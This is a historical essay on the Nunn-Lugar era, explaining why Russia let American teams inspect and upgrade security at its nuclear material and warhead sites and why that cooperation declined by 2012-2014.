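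Four months before the Sevmorput theft, sailors had stolen fuel from the naval base at Andreeva Guba, in the same region. Frontline's *Andreeva Guba* relies on Mikhail Kulik, the military prosecutor who investigated. The base controlled visitors tightly and a guard monitored its alarm system around the clock, but on the night of the theft that guard was one of the thieves. Someone clipped the alarm wire, which ran along the ground, and prised the padlock off a fuel store. The thieves cut 1.8 kilograms of uranium, enriched to 36%, out of two fuel rods and hid it in the woods. Investigators soon recovered it, and two sailors went to prison for four and five years. The sailors said two officers had helped them, but the court acquitted the officers for lack of proof.

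At Obninsk, Pshakin said, nobody had thought in terms of insiders and outsiders until the Americans introduced the distinction.

### What officials admitted

Minatom was much less open about the thefts than the prosecutors were. According to Frontline's *Loose Nukes* (1996), the ministry acknowledged only one thief of bomb-grade material, Smirnov, and the director of Luch insisted that his crime was unique. Police investigators discussed the same case on camera. Kulik published an article on the navy's poor storage in early 1995, while the ministry still maintained that none of its facilities had reported losing plutonium.

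In March 1994 Russian counterintelligence officers arrested three men who were trying to sell three kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%. The service released the details only on 7 June, according to WISE's *Arrests after HEU theft Moscow* (1994). That August, German police at Munich airport seized more than 300 grams of plutonium from a flight arriving from Moscow. According to the German intelligence coordinator, a Minatom spokesman claimed on German television that the Germans had flown the plutonium to Moscow and back themselves.

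But the FSB, the Russian security service, wrote a confidential letter asking the Germans to question the smuggler about his contacts. Frontline obtained a copy, which named five men under criminal investigation, two of them from Obninsk. A Czech detective recognised one of these two, Eduard Baranov, as the man who had sent 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium to Prague. So the FSB was privately investigating a leak that the ministry publicly denied, and was telling a foreign police force about it. The FSB also seems to have been willing to go only so far. When the Czech detective questioned Baranov in Moscow, the Russians present did not ask him where the uranium had come from.

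Pshakin thought officials denied the problem because admitting it would commit them to putting money and staff into it: "if you say A, you have to say B and C." By 1996 some people in the industry were speaking more freely. In PIR Center's *Yaderny Kontrol Digest №4 1996* (1996), a Russian industry speaker listed reasons for employee theft, including low pay and new opportunities to deal with foreign companies. He also said $30 million of Nunn-Lugar money was going towards better controls.

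### Why the laboratories got in

Cooperation between the two governments began badly. In 1992 and 1993, Pshakin said, Congress did not let any of the money leave the United States, so the Americans sent equipment. Much of it stood idle because no one had taught the Russians how to use it or paid them to install it. Pshakin compared this to giving a beautiful car to people who had walked all their lives.

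From 1994, specialists from the American weapons laboratories could discuss a particular door or detector with Russian scientists who understood the physics, and American contracts paid the Russians to do the work. Pshakin thinks the specialists moved faster than officials because they shared a professional language, while the officials had not understood the mix of technical, administrative and secrecy problems at each site.

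The laboratories went through Minatom. Pshakin asked his director to start with the building that held most of the institute's bomb material, and the director went to the ministry for approval. Approving work on one building at the request of the people who ran it was probably easier for the ministry than admitting to another government that the whole system had failed. The details also stayed out of the newspapers, because the reports on security at the first sites were secret.

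### What an upgrade involved

The building at Obninsk, known as BFS, housed the world's largest fast-breeder research reactor and almost eight tonnes of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Most of it was in discs that fitted easily into a pocket. The institute had about 70,000 discs of highly enriched uranium and 15,000 of plutonium, and Frontline says that fewer than 100 would make a crude bomb. Openings in the walls led straight from the rooms where staff handled the discs to the street side of the building.

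Workers first closed the building's openings, making it what Pshakin called a stone sack. They then installed entry booths that hold one person at a time, with magnetic cards, radiation monitors and metal detectors. The staff began to count the material only after that. Until then they had mostly recorded weight, so a thief could have replaced a uranium disc with another metal of the same weight. A specialist from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California helped them measure the gamma rays from each disc, which show whether it is uranium and how far it has been enriched.

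The US Energy Department later divided such work into two stages, which GAO described in 2001. In the "rapid" stage, the site bricked up windows, strengthened doors and locks, sealed containers and required two people to be present when anyone handled the material. The complete system added motion detectors, cameras, a central alarm station and computerised accounts of the material. Under guidelines issued in 1998, American teams had to put the equipment close to the material, so that a thief could not get around it, and concentrate on the material easiest to turn into a weapon. They designed the systems to stop an employee acting alone or a small group of criminals. To make the budget cover more material, they gave less priority to armed attackers, and the systems fell short of American standards.

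Simple measures could add a lot of protection. At Mayak, Russia held more than 5,000 containers of plutonium in trenches, and the Energy Department paid for interlocking one-ton concrete blocks to cover them. By February 2001 the blocks protected over 15 tonnes of plutonium. The department's review panel thought they would delay even a sophisticated thief until the sensors and guards noticed him.

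New equipment could not make up for bad guards. Bunn (1998) reports in *loose nukes fears* that on 20 September 1998 a sergeant at Mayak shot two of his fellow guards, wounded another and escaped with an assault rifle. GAO's auditors visited nine sites with new systems and found problems at three. At one, staff left a gate open all day to avoid using the combination locks. At another, guards ignored the metal detectors that went off when the auditors walked in, and the radiation monitors did not work. The third had received heavy containers that bolted to the floor, but some were empty and the staff kept material in the old ones. Russia deserves credit for letting the auditors see these problems.

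### Which buildings opened

The first upgrades were at two research centres, Obninsk and the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow. Upgrades at the navy's fuel stores began in 1995, after the thefts. By 2001 American teams could also enter two sensitive uranium-processing sites and some buildings in the weapons complex. GAO's figures for February 2001 show how much access the teams had to each group of sites. They count the design laboratories as part of the weapons complex, along with the plants in the closed cities.

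| Kind of site | Buildings needing security systems | Buildings American teams could enter | Buildings they could not enter | Buildings with rapid or complete upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian | 89 | 78 | 11 | 59 |
| Naval fuel | 36 | 36 | 0 | 24 |
| Weapons complex | 127 | 34 | 93 | 32 |
| Total | 252 | 148 | 104 | 115 |

The 115 buildings held 192 tonnes, or 32%, of the 603 tonnes that the Energy Department considered at risk. Complete systems protected 86 tonnes, and rapid upgrades protected the other 106. Work was under way on a further 130 tonnes and had not begun on about 281 tonnes. The 603 tonnes were less than half of Russia's total stock because they excluded material in warheads held by the military.

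The Americans learned how large the problem was only as they saw more of it. In 1995 the Energy Department expected to finish its security work by 2002 for $400 million. By 2001 it had spent about $601 million, according to GAO, and planned to spend $2.2 billion by 2020, partly because the number of buildings on its list had tripled. It still did not know how many buildings in Russia's weapons complex needed work, since it could not inspect them.

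GAO reported that work had at least begun in 78 buildings of the weapons complex, but that the Americans could enter only 34, so the Russians must have started work in at least 44 buildings without American supervision. At Sarov, the town formerly known as Arzamas-16 where Russia has its main weapons design laboratory, the Russians installed American equipment themselves in buildings the Americans could not enter. The review panel thought the risk of theft there was still high. At Tomsk-7, another closed city, the American team did not check what kind of material it was protecting, and put new equipment around material that would have been of little use to a bomb-maker.

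These failures support the department's case that its teams needed to go inside. Its officials told GAO that they wanted access to confirm what the material was, design a suitable system, check its installation, and see that staff were using it properly. In September 1999 the department stopped signing new contracts with six weapons sites that kept its teams out. In January 2000 it offered to accept other kinds of proof from them, such as photographs and videotapes taken before and after the work, a visit by a single American, or a written certificate from the site's director. A year later it was testing this approach at two weapons laboratories but had not reached an agreement with either.

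The navy asked for help after losing fuel, but a theft did not always make a site more open. In 1994 thieves took three kilograms of highly enriched uranium, probably from Elektrostal, a plant near Moscow that made fuel for the navy's reactors. Elektrostal still let American teams work only on low-enriched uranium, which is of little use for a bomb, and the department decided to sign no more contracts there until it could see the rest. Embarrassment over theft was therefore probably not the only reason the navy was more open.

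The aid also gave sites a reason to keep their bomb material. The Energy Department wanted Russia to move it into fewer buildings and dilute some of the uranium, so there would be less to guard. In May 2000 Minatom presented a draft plan to close 60 buildings, but did not say which ones. The United States then suspended the negotiations because of Russia's nuclear cooperation with Iran. Luch, where Smirnov had worked, was one of two sites diluting uranium. Its officials told GAO they had trouble getting uranium because other sites expected more American money if they kept theirs. By December 2000 the program had diluted 1.6 tonnes of a planned 24.

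In March 2003 GAO still gave Congress the 32% figure, apparently from 2001. It also testified that Russian ministries had often denied Americans access to key nuclear and biological sites. In 2007 GAO reported progress but doubted that Russia would maintain the systems over the long term. Some planned upgrades were still unfinished when cooperation ended in late 2014, according to HSToday's report on a later GAO review.

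### The assembly plants

As of GAO's 2001 report, American teams had not entered the four plants where Russia assembled and dismantled warheads. Cochran names three final assembly plants, Avangard at Arzamas-16, Sverdlovsk-45 and Zlatoust-36, and a fourth plant, Penza-19, that made components. All four were in closed cities and handled plutonium and uranium as finished bomb parts, the form most useful to a thief.

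Cochran pointed out that every known theft of weapons-usable material had come from civilian, space or naval facilities, and none from a warhead or its components. The weapons plants may have been better guarded, or, as he warned, thefts there may have gone unnoticed because their inventories were no better. Mytsykov's cases make the first explanation less convincing. A storekeeper at Chelyabinsk-70, the second weapons laboratory, stole 5.5 kilograms of uranium, along with platinum and tantalum, and the store had no inventory that would have shown the loss. At Arzamas-16, police caught an unemployed man with 5.1 kilograms of uranium from the laboratory there, and investigators never found out who had carried it out. Neither lot had been enriched, so it was useless for a bomb, but thieves had got both out of Russia's two most important weapons centres.

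In a test at Avangard, soldiers arranged for people to carry material out through the checkpoint, and the sentries let through one in every two or three. Mytsykov published this result in a journal that American specialists read. Five years later, the Energy Department was still waiting to see the plant. Russia was therefore not hiding that its guards made mistakes. Minatom said it was protecting national security and obeying the law on state secrets. A visitor to an assembly plant might learn how many warheads passed through it, or see the size and shape of their parts, and better locks would not make that information less sensitive.

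### What could the Americans measure at Mayak?

The Defense Department's storage facility at Mayak raised a similar difficulty. If the fissile material from dismantled warheads went into a facility that Americans could inspect, they could check that Russia was keeping it out of new warheads, as the 1991 law required.

Counting and sealing the containers would show that nobody had removed them, but not what was inside. To find out whether the plutonium came from warheads, an inspector has to measure its radiation. The gamma rays show the proportions of the plutonium isotopes, and plutonium made for weapons contains much less plutonium-240 than plutonium from power reactors. Neutron measurements help to estimate the mass. The United States wanted to confirm that the material had come from weapons, but Russia objected to measurements that could reveal the exact composition or mass of a warhead's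 core, which are weapon design secrets.

Specialists had proposed putting a computer between the detector and the inspector, so that the inspector would see only whether the plutonium passed an agreed threshold. The inspector would have to trust that the Russians had not rigged the computer, and the Russians would have to trust that it did not secretly store the readings. Russia could also melt the cores down and cast them into standard shapes before storing them. This would protect the warhead design but destroy much of the evidence that the metal came from a warhead, and Russia could have filled the store with other surplus plutonium instead. When the builders finished the store in 2003, the two governments had still not agreed on what to measure.

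## Why did Russia let a former enemy see these weaknesses?

By 2003, while the two governments were still arguing over Mayak, Americans had entered rooms where Russia stored plutonium and inspected fences around its warheads. Russia could have refused, as it did at the assembly plants, but its officials had at least six possible reasons for agreeing. The state was short of money, and the agencies that ran the sites stood to gain from the aid. Both countries feared that thieves would sell a bomb or its ingredients. The United States already knew, or suspected, that security was poor. Weak guards did not reduce Russia's ability to retaliate against an attack. Some Russian scientists and officers also trusted Americans they had met.

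Most of the testimony comes from people who ran the program and were proud of it. The National Security Archive (2013), a research group that publishes declassified documents, held a meeting in Georgia that year for American and Russian veterans of the program. Nunn, Smith, Maslin and Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, attended. Maslin also came to the two later meetings, according to his obituary (National Security Archive, 2022). Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, gathered recollections from both countries in a two-volume book, *Doomed to Cooperate*.

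Hecker wanted Russian colleagues to co-edit his book *Doomed to Cooperate*, but they withdrew after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, he told Phippen (2020). They told him to use their articles anyway, because these had passed a secrecy review. A Russian who remembered his site as a disgrace would probably have had trouble getting that past the reviewers. Witnesses on both sides also tend to credit whatever they worked on themselves. Hecker, for example, emphasises the scientists, and Smith, who dealt with Maslin, emphasises Maslin.

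### The state had no money

Vladimir Orlov, who founded the PIR Center, a Russian research group on nuclear policy, refused to single out one reason for Russia's decision. But he said in PIR Center's *Interview With Vladimir Orlov About The Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2022) that there was "literally no money, especially in 1992-1994". The shortage continued well after those years. In a June 1995 letter published by Blanton and Savranskaya, the chairman of a parliamentary subcommittee on the arms industry warned the secretary of Russia's Security Council that the collapse of incomes at Arzamas-16 had put the safety and reliability of the nuclear arsenal in danger. According to Harahan, Russian requests for help also increased after the rouble collapsed in 1998.

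Maslin denied that Russia had been helpless. When he received an American award for his part in the program, he sent a message, *Greetings to Participants of the 25th Anniversary Reunion of the Nunn-Lugar Programs* (Maslin, 2016). He wrote that Russia could have dismantled its weapons alone, just as the Soviet Union had built an atomic bomb four years after the Second World War, but that it would have taken far longer, at colossal expense and with more danger of an environmental catastrophe. He also compared the program to the wartime alliance between Moscow and Washington, which let him thank the Americans warmly while describing the money as something allies give each other.

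Russia's lack of money was also partly a matter of priorities. Smith thought that the Kremlin would not spend scarce funds on storing weapons it no longer needed, and that any spare roubles would go to guarding the weapons still on alert. If he was right, American money was most welcome for dangerous things that Russia had to look after but did not much value, such as its thousands of retired warheads.

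Poverty does not explain why Russia admitted inspectors, because a poor government can ask for money and still keep them out. The 12th GUMO did this for years, while most of its American-supplied fencing sat in crates. Poverty also does not explain why Russia turned to its old enemy for help. In March 1992 Yevgeny Primakov, head of the foreign intelligence service, wrote to Yeltsin that the Americans wanted a full inventory of Russia's nuclear weapons so that they could bring them under American control. He suggested approaching the Europeans instead, though he also thought that mutually beneficial agreements with the Americans were possible, especially on the environmental damage from destroying weapons.

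### Both countries feared losing control of weapons

In early 1992 the Russian leadership was worried about its neighbours. On 29 January, Yeltsin told Baker that Russia was considering a trick to disable the missiles in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, in which technicians would swap a minor component during routine maintenance. Smith thinks the Russians must have expected the Americans to hide sensors in the containers and railcars they supplied for bringing warheads back to Russia. He says Russia accepted this risk because it badly wanted control of the warheads, and that the Americans had decided never to use the program for spying.

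Some Russians were already thinking about terrorists too. Hecker recalls a Russian expert saying at a meeting in Moscow that year, "We now need to be concerned about terrorism" (*Cooperation of U.S., Russian Scientists Helped Avoid Nuclear Catastrophe*, an article from CISAC, the Stanford centre where Hecker later worked). General Valynkin's behaviour in 2000 makes it unlikely that the Russians were just repeating what American donors wanted to hear. *2000 Russian Ministry of Defense Visit* (2020), a Stimson Center article by an American official who worked on the program, describes Valynkin's trip to a missile base in Wyoming thirteen months before the September 2001 attacks. The Air Force staged an exercise in which two "protesters" cut through a fence, and guards let them in before arresting them. Valynkin asked, "Why aren't you shooting them?" and wanted to know how the guards could be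 sure that they were protesters. His hosts told him that protesters were the likelier threat and largely dismissed the question.

Valynkin had come to this view after seeing his own sites. When he took over the 12th GUMO in August 1997, he did not want any help that implied Russian warheads were poorly guarded, and for a year he would not even speak to the Americans by telephone. He spent that time inspecting storage sites. No senior officer had visited them all in years, and headquarters staff had complained that there was no money for the travel. According to a story told among his officers, he visited about 40 sites and dismissed 17 of their commanders. He then asked the Americans for more help, on his own terms.

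His change of mind may owe as much to lack of money as to fear of theft. He ran the same agency throughout and had at first wanted nothing from the Americans, which suggests that fear changed his mind, but his first year in office ended in August 1998, the month the rouble collapsed. The two motives are easier to separate after September 2001, when the economy was recovering. Harahan reports that Russian generals then asked for help moving hundreds of warheads by rail from missile bases and naval ports to national storage sites.

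Fear could also have made Russia more secretive. A leaked list of badly guarded sites would help thieves, and people who already had reason to fear insiders would also have had reason to fear leaks. The two governments also didn't always fear the same thing. When Hecker came back from Russia in 1992 with a list of joint projects, officials in Washington rejected most of them. They were mainly worried that Russian scientists would sell their knowledge abroad. Hecker recalls that the Russian government was very concerned that the Americans would learn too much.

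### Washington already knew it was bad

A state loses little by admitting a weakness its rival already knows about. The United States already knew roughly how weak Russian nuclear security was. Gorbachev had asked for help, Cheney had speculated on television about missing weapons, and laboratory managers had told Baker how little their staff earned. Kenneth Fairfax, who handled nuclear issues at the US embassy in Moscow from 1993 to 1995, wrote several cables about "holes in the fence". The National Security Archive credits these cables with improving storage.

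But the Americans did not know the details, and in some respects they underestimated the problem. Blanton and Savranskaya conclude from internal Russian assessments of 1993 and 1995 that conditions at the nuclear centres were more dangerous than American analysts realised. The United States did not know how many warhead sites Russia had, or how many buildings in its weapons complex needed better locks. Primakov's letter supports this, since he would probably not have warned Yeltsin that the Americans wanted a full inventory if he had thought they already had one.

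Russian officials therefore revealed little by agreeing that security was generally poor, but a good deal by showing which buildings were poorly guarded and what was in them. Many of them acted as though they understood this. Maslin's directorate asked for 50 sets of fencing but would not say where the sites were, and Minatom offered to close 60 buildings without naming any. Yet what Washington knew can't have been decisive in what officials admitted, because Minatom kept denying thefts that foreign police had already discovered. If the ministry wanted to save face, it had reasons to deny even what everyone knew.

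### Weak guards did not weaken deterrence

Nuclear deterrence depends on a country's ability to strike back after an attack. Russia could do that with its missiles on alert and its submarines at sea, and a theft from a store of old nuclear artillery shells would not have affected either. Learning that the store had a rusty fence would not have helped the United States destroy a missile in its silo. The store's location and contents would have been more useful to American war planners, because they could then have targeted it. Russia could therefore admit to the bad fence with little military risk if it kept those facts secret.

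This reasoning fits Russia's choice of which sites to open. Smith thinks the prime minister, Kasyanov, could overrule the military in 2002 because he offered access only to some storage sites, and not to the bases where tactical weapons served current war plans. But Smith is an American inferring Russian motives, and Maslin and Orlov explain the cooperation without mentioning deterrence. Their omission is only weak evidence against the idea, since people seldom list dangers they did not face.

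Russian leaders also did not expect an American attack. Orlov said that Moscow "naively believed" that talks could make the two countries friends and lead to a new security system. In *A Conversation with Lev Dmitrievich Ryabev* (Hecker, 2023), the former first deputy minister of atomic energy gave a more practical reason. He said the only alternative to cooperation was more tension and a return to the arms race, and Russia could not do that.

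Russia's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack made it safer to show Americans the weak security at its nuclear sites, but did not give it a reason to do so. The Soviet Union had a similar ability in the early 1980s and would never have let an American inspect its warhead stores.

### The agencies that stood to gain

Vladimir Verkhovtsev, who ran the 12th GUMO from 2005 to 2010, says it was pure luck that Maslin's two agreements on warhead security were signed, although Maslin had spent a long time preparing them. Verkhovtsev was on the General Staff in 1995, when Maslin was trying to get the agreements approved. In PIR Center's *exclusive interview with Vladimir Verkhovtsev on the 85th birthday of Evgeny Maslin*, he recalls that the agreements, one on transport and one on storage, were "slippery" and had many opponents. The American defence secretary, William Perry, was due in Moscow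 within a month when somebody mentioned Maslin's drafts to the Russian defence minister, Pavel Grachev. Verkhovtsev remembers Grachev saying, "Well, Perry is on his way, there is nothing to sign ..."

The program gave Maslin's directorate containers, fences and a training centre, and gave Minatom's institutes contracts that paid their staff when the state often did not. The intelligence services got nothing comparable and were suspicious, and Primakov put his suspicions in writing. Smith refers only to the FSB's "presumed" objections to American access, and assumes that the government overruled them. If the FSB did object, it may have worried that its superiors would blame it if the Americans learned something they shouldn't, since protecting state secrets was part of its job, but this is a guess.

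The wish for a bigger budget cannot explain Valynkin's first year, when he ran the same directorate as Maslin had, with the same needs and the same American offer, but wouldn't take a phone call. He was on good terms with Maslin, who, according to Verkhovtsev, had pushed through his appointment and met him almost every day afterwards. But Valynkin cared more about appearances. On his American trip he refused the daily allowance that the US government paid its guests and told his officers to refuse it too, so that nobody could say they had taken American money.

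### People who had met

The weapons scientists' friendships began before there were any security weaknesses to show. In 1988, the two governments let each other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at their test sites, to check the methods they would use to enforce a 150-kiloton limit on underground tests. After the Nevada test, a member of the Soviet team told Hecker at a steakhouse that they should be doing joint science instead. Ryabev remembers the experiment as a dam breaking, and said both sides were eager to show how good they were.

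The Russians showed their scientific strengths before their security weaknesses, which are easier to admit to someone who already respects your work. When Hecker visited the Russian laboratories in February 1992, their scientists had excellent three-dimensional calculations of implosions, done on computers a thousand times less powerful than his. They told him the Americans had got lazy because their machines were so powerful. According to Bunn's review of *Doomed to Cooperate* in *Physics Today*, the Russians already had proposals for scientific work ready. The two sides began with basic physics, such as extreme magnetic fields, and turned to protecting nuclear material after they had learned to trust each other.

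Toevs (2023), an American who worked on the program, similarly describes getting to know and respect one another as an objective alongside the formal ones. Talmadge argues in *Striking a Balance* that work on nuclear material went best when officials set goals and found the money while scientists built trust and ran the projects, and that it stalled in the late 1990s because bureaucrats had taken too much control. Her argument is stronger evidence than the recollections because others can check its claim about timing. However, the weapons plants had been mostly off limits from the start, so it is hard to know how much of the slowdown came from bureaucrats rather than from running out of buildings that were easy to access.

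On the military side, Maslin and Smith became close friends. When the US government once denied Maslin a visa, Smith wrote to tell him not to attribute to malice what ordinary stupidity could explain. Maslin told Russians that they could trust the Americans, and Smith says they still believed him after the news that American intelligence had hidden devices in the United Nations' weapons inspections in Iraq. That news gave Russian security officers a strong argument against letting American inspectors in, so Maslin must have been persuasive.

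Valynkin seems to have needed Washington to treat him as a peer. In Wyoming, he asked to go inside a warhead bunker. The Air Force had agreed to show him only the outside, but he reminded his hosts that General Habiger had been inside a Russian one. After a tense half-hour and some calls to Washington, they let him in. Some of his officers later complained that the Americans had not seemed very interested in what the Russians had to say. Still, the American official who wrote the Stimson Center's article thinks the trip persuaded Valynkin that Washington regarded him as a peer. Over the next year and a half, Valynkin personally made the case for American access to President Putin, and the official doubts he would have risked his reputation with Putin otherwise.

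Smith thinks that Kasyanov, a former finance minister, granted access in 2002 partly because he expected to use American gratitude in more important economic talks. Harahan puts more weight on the attacks of September 2001. These accounts are compatible. If the Stimson Center's dates are right, Valynkin had been lobbying for about a year when the attacks made his case more urgent.

### Did Russians exaggerate the danger to get more aid?

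A program that pays to fix weak security gives its recipients a reason to make their security look weak. Mikhailov told Congress in 1991 that storage alone would cost $2 billion, but he was seeking money and had reason to give a high figure whether or not it was accurate. The 12th GUMO raised its order for fencing from 50 sites to 123. The Stimson Center's article gives an installation rate of 20 kilometres a year, at which the 123 kilometres it received would have taken six years to put up. GAO's figures imply roughly half that rate. The directorate seems to have ordered as much fencing as it could get before working out how to install it.

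The clearest sign that the aid distorted behaviour is that some sites kept their uranium because they expected more American money if they did. These sites prolonged a real danger rather than inventing one. The incentive was probably weaker for the military because it received equipment, such as fences with vibration cables, which is worth little to anyone who does not need it.

Hecker's own view could suggest that somebody exaggerated the danger. Hecker (2023), in *Epilogue*, writes that none of the West's fears about the Russian complex came to pass, with only minimal loss of nuclear material and no weapon stolen or sold. Orlov thinks that the rumours were exaggerated and that thieves never took enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium for a bomb. The known thefts were below the International Atomic Energy Agency's threshold, which supports his view. But the 2.7 kilograms that reached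 Prague came close to the three to five kilograms that Cochran estimates a crude device would need.

We cannot tell from a good outcome whether the danger was small to begin with or whether people prevented it. The most alarming numbers also did not come from Russian officials. Cheney's figure of 250 missing weapons was an American guess. Lebed was out of office when he made the most alarming Russian claim, and he quickly seemed to withdraw it.

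Russian officials sounded more alarmed in private than in public, which suggests they weren't exaggerating to get American money. In public, Minatom denied that it had lost material, and in 1999 Valynkin told journalists that Russia's weapons were secure. In private, Mikhailov wrote to Yeltsin about unpaid salaries, and the parliamentary letter of 1995 described the nuclear specialists as desperate. Officials can exaggerate in private letters too. Mikhailov wanted money from Yeltsin, and the chairman of a committee on the arms industry had good reason to alarm the Security Council. But Yeltsin could easily find out whether the state had paid its bomb designers, so Mikhailov would have been foolish to lie about that.

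Russian officials had strong reasons to play the problem down. The American press still reports that Russians "strongly deny" that the uranium from dismantled warheads they sold to the United States was ever insecure. If the story is true that site commanders had watched 17 colleagues lose their jobs, they would not have volunteered that their own fences were falling down.

An honest report could also have made things look worse than they were. Americans expected a nuclear site to be secure even if some of its staff were thieves, so a missing detector alarmed them. Hecker thinks the main reason no catastrophe occurred was the dedication of Russian nuclear workers, who often went six months without pay. Smirnov, the engineer at Podolsk, was an exception, but workers at most sites stayed loyal in most years, and a list of missing equipment didn't include that loyalty.

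On the whole, Russian officials seem to have asked for more equipment than they could use while admitting to less danger than they saw.

### Which of these reasons did Russia need?

A reason that mattered may help explain why some parts of the nuclear program opened before others. The 12th GUMO accepted help with trains and containers years before it let Americans into storage sites. Minatom opened research institutes while it kept the assembly plants shut. The 12th GUMO's working storage sites were still closed to the Americans in 1997, when Maslin ran them, and opened in 2002.

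| Reason | Transport before storage sites | Institutes before assembly plants | Storage sites in 2002, not 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No money | No: short of money for both | No: both were poor | No: Russia was poorer in the late 1990s |
| Fear of theft | Partly: trains are exposed to attack | No: the plants held the material most useful to a thief | Yes: Valynkin's inspection, then September 2001 |
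| Washington already knew | No: true of both | No: true of both | No: true in both years |
| Deterrence unaffected | Partly: the location of a store could help an attacker | No: the secrets there concerned warhead design | No: true in both years |
| Agencies gained | No: same directorate | No: same ministry | No: same directorate |
| Personal trust | No: Maslin's friends still could not visit the stores | No: the weapons designers had known the Americans longest | Partly: Valynkin's visit in 2000 |

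None of the six explanations accounts well for the first two comparisons. Personal trust is a surprisingly poor explanation. The Russians who had known the Americans longest worked at the weapons laboratories, including Sarov, which Hecker visited in February 1992. Yet eight years later, Russians at Sarov were still installing American equipment in buildings that American teams could not enter, while outsiders could walk around the institute at Obninsk.

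The order in which Russia opened its sites fits better with what else a visitor would have learned there. An auditor in a railcar factory learned no warhead locations, and a visitor to Obninsk saw no warhead parts. Russia opened the places where it could show that its guards were weak without showing much else. Where a visit would have revealed more than that, it offered photographs or a sealed camera instead, or it refused. This explanation broadens the deterrence one to cover any secret that Russia valued more than the aid.

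Reasons that were true everywhere cannot explain the order, but they may still have been necessary. We can test this by looking at times when they changed. The shortage of money passes this test fairly well. By 1997 Russia felt more secure as a state, and some of its military leaders and commentators began to ask why they still needed American help. In 1998 the rouble collapsed and requests for help increased. Maslin's claim that Russia could have managed alone, but slowly and at great expense, also suggests that Russia would have bought its own fences if it had had the money.

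Fear of theft also seems to have been necessary for Russia to reveal these weaknesses. Poverty alone would have led the generals to ask for housing and wages, but they asked for containers that could stop bullets. Requests for help tended to come after something had frightened the people in charge. The navy asked after thieves took its fuel, and Valynkin asked after touring his sites. Fear was not enough by itself, though, since the Elektrostal plant kept the Americans away from its highly enriched uranium even after a theft.

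Russia seems to have shown its weaknesses only because three conditions held: it couldn't afford to fix the problem itself, it feared losing weapons or material, and it could show the weaknesses without revealing more valuable secrets. It probably also needed to believe that the United States would not attack, though this is harder to test because Russian leaders believed it throughout the 1990s. That belief required much less than friendship, and Valynkin could hold it while being rude to the Americans.

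The other reasons mainly affected how fast things went. Washington's general knowledge of the problem made it less embarrassing to ask for help. The scientists' friendships gave both governments people who could start work as soon as they had permission, but permission did not come until 1994. Aid to the agencies helped create the supporters the program needed. The navy's commander, Pshakin's director at Obninsk, and Maslin each had to ask their superiors or the Americans for help before anything happened. Budgets were not their only motive, and they still needed approval from above. Maslin had a good case in 1995, but Verkhovtsev thinks he could have gone on making it for a very long time if Perry had not been on his way to Moscow.

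## Why did the openness shrink?

By 2012 Russia had less reason to open its sites to the Americans because it had more money, the new fences were standing, and its leaders trusted Washington less. That October it refused to renew the umbrella agreement, and in December 2014 it ended most of the remaining work. The decline was uneven. Russian security officers were tightening their control over foreign contacts in the late 1990s, but the Americans got into more sites in the following decade than ever before.

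### The security service tightens its control

The FSB was useful to the Americans because its job included catching nuclear thieves, but its duty to guard secrets made it suspicious of them. Bukharin (2003), in *The FSB and the U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Partnership*, credits it with an important role in preventing nuclear terrorism and writes that it controlled the scope of the cooperation, American access to sites and staff, and the flow of information.

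In about November 1999 the US ambassador, James Collins, cancelled a trip to the closed city of Krasnoyarsk-26, where he was to open a US-funded business centre. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the Russian authorities would not let him bring his science adviser or see certain joint projects. The US energy secretary, Bill Richardson, complained to Yevgeny Adamov, Mikhailov's successor as minister of atomic energy, at a conference in Denver, and Adamov left the room. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, described an FSB-led effort, apparently that autumn, to discourage contact between Russian and Western nuclear researchers. It saw this as part of a wider revival of hardliners in Moscow.

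Talmadge blames bureaucrats for the stall in work on nuclear material, but the FSB's behaviour is another possible explanation. The two are hard to separate because FSB officers who refuse visits are also bureaucrats.

### The freeze of 2002 and the summit of 2005

The next interruption came from Washington. The Bush administration's first budget, in early 2001, cut the Pentagon's threat reduction money by nearly 10%, according to the Congressional Research Service. The certification freeze of 2002 then delayed other work besides warhead security. Digges reports that weapons-destruction contracts from that year's Moscow summit piled up because American law barred the program from paying for them. Bush signed a waiver in August, but it expired on 1 October. Congress dropped the certification requirement in 2007.

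A Russian official could reasonably have concluded that American money was unreliable, but Russia did not close its sites in response. In February 2003 the two defence ministries signed their access agreement.

In 2005 Bush and Putin agreed at Bratislava to finish the security upgrades by the end of 2008. Roth (2015), in *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation*, calls the years that followed arguably the most successful of the whole effort. He writes that Russia gave American experts fairly extensive access for several years, including to nearly all its permanent warhead storage sites and most of its buildings with weapons-usable material. Russia let the work continue after the deadline.

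Cooperation on the warheads themselves was already ending. In 2000 the two governments had extended an agreement to exchange information about warhead safety and security, but they let it lapse after five years. A project to report the location and condition of warhead containers around the clock ended in 2007, which Budjeryn and colleagues blame on the decline in relations. They also note that the framework Rosatom signed for work on nuclear material in June 2005, four months after Bratislava, covered much less than the two sides had done in the previous decade. So Russia let Americans into more places to finish the fences while agreeing to discuss fewer subjects.

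The umbrella agreement nearly ended in 2006. Evgeny Buzhinsky, who worked at the Defence Ministry, describes the dispute in Buzhinsky (2023), *Уроки программы Нанна–Лугара и Глобального партнерства* ("Lessons of the Nunn-Lugar Program and the Global Partnership"), which he wrote soon after the agreement expired in 2013. Russia wanted new terms, the Americans refused, and Russian leaders argued heatedly about whether to leave. They renewed on American terms because the program had many supporters in Rosatom, the Defence Ministry and the Foreign Ministry, who thought it worked well for solving current problems.

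### Russia's reasons in October 2012

In July 2012 the Obama administration opened talks on another extension. Lugar visited Russia in August and told reporters that the new American draft was nearly identical to the existing agreement. Collina reports in *Nunn-Lugar Program's Future Uncertain* that Lugar predicted Moscow might object because the draft did not address liability. On 10 October Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said the Americans knew that Russia did not want another extension.

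Ryabkov told the Interfax news agency that the agreement no longer suited Russia, partly because "our financial capabilities are now substantially bigger". The Moscow Times (2012) also quotes him as wanting "a normal, peer-to-peer collaboration that benefits both sides". The Foreign Ministry asked for "a more modern legal framework". According to Bellona, Ryabkov suggested in November that the agreement gave Washington access to sensitive information about Russian weapons, and said Russia was tired of being viewed as a charity case.

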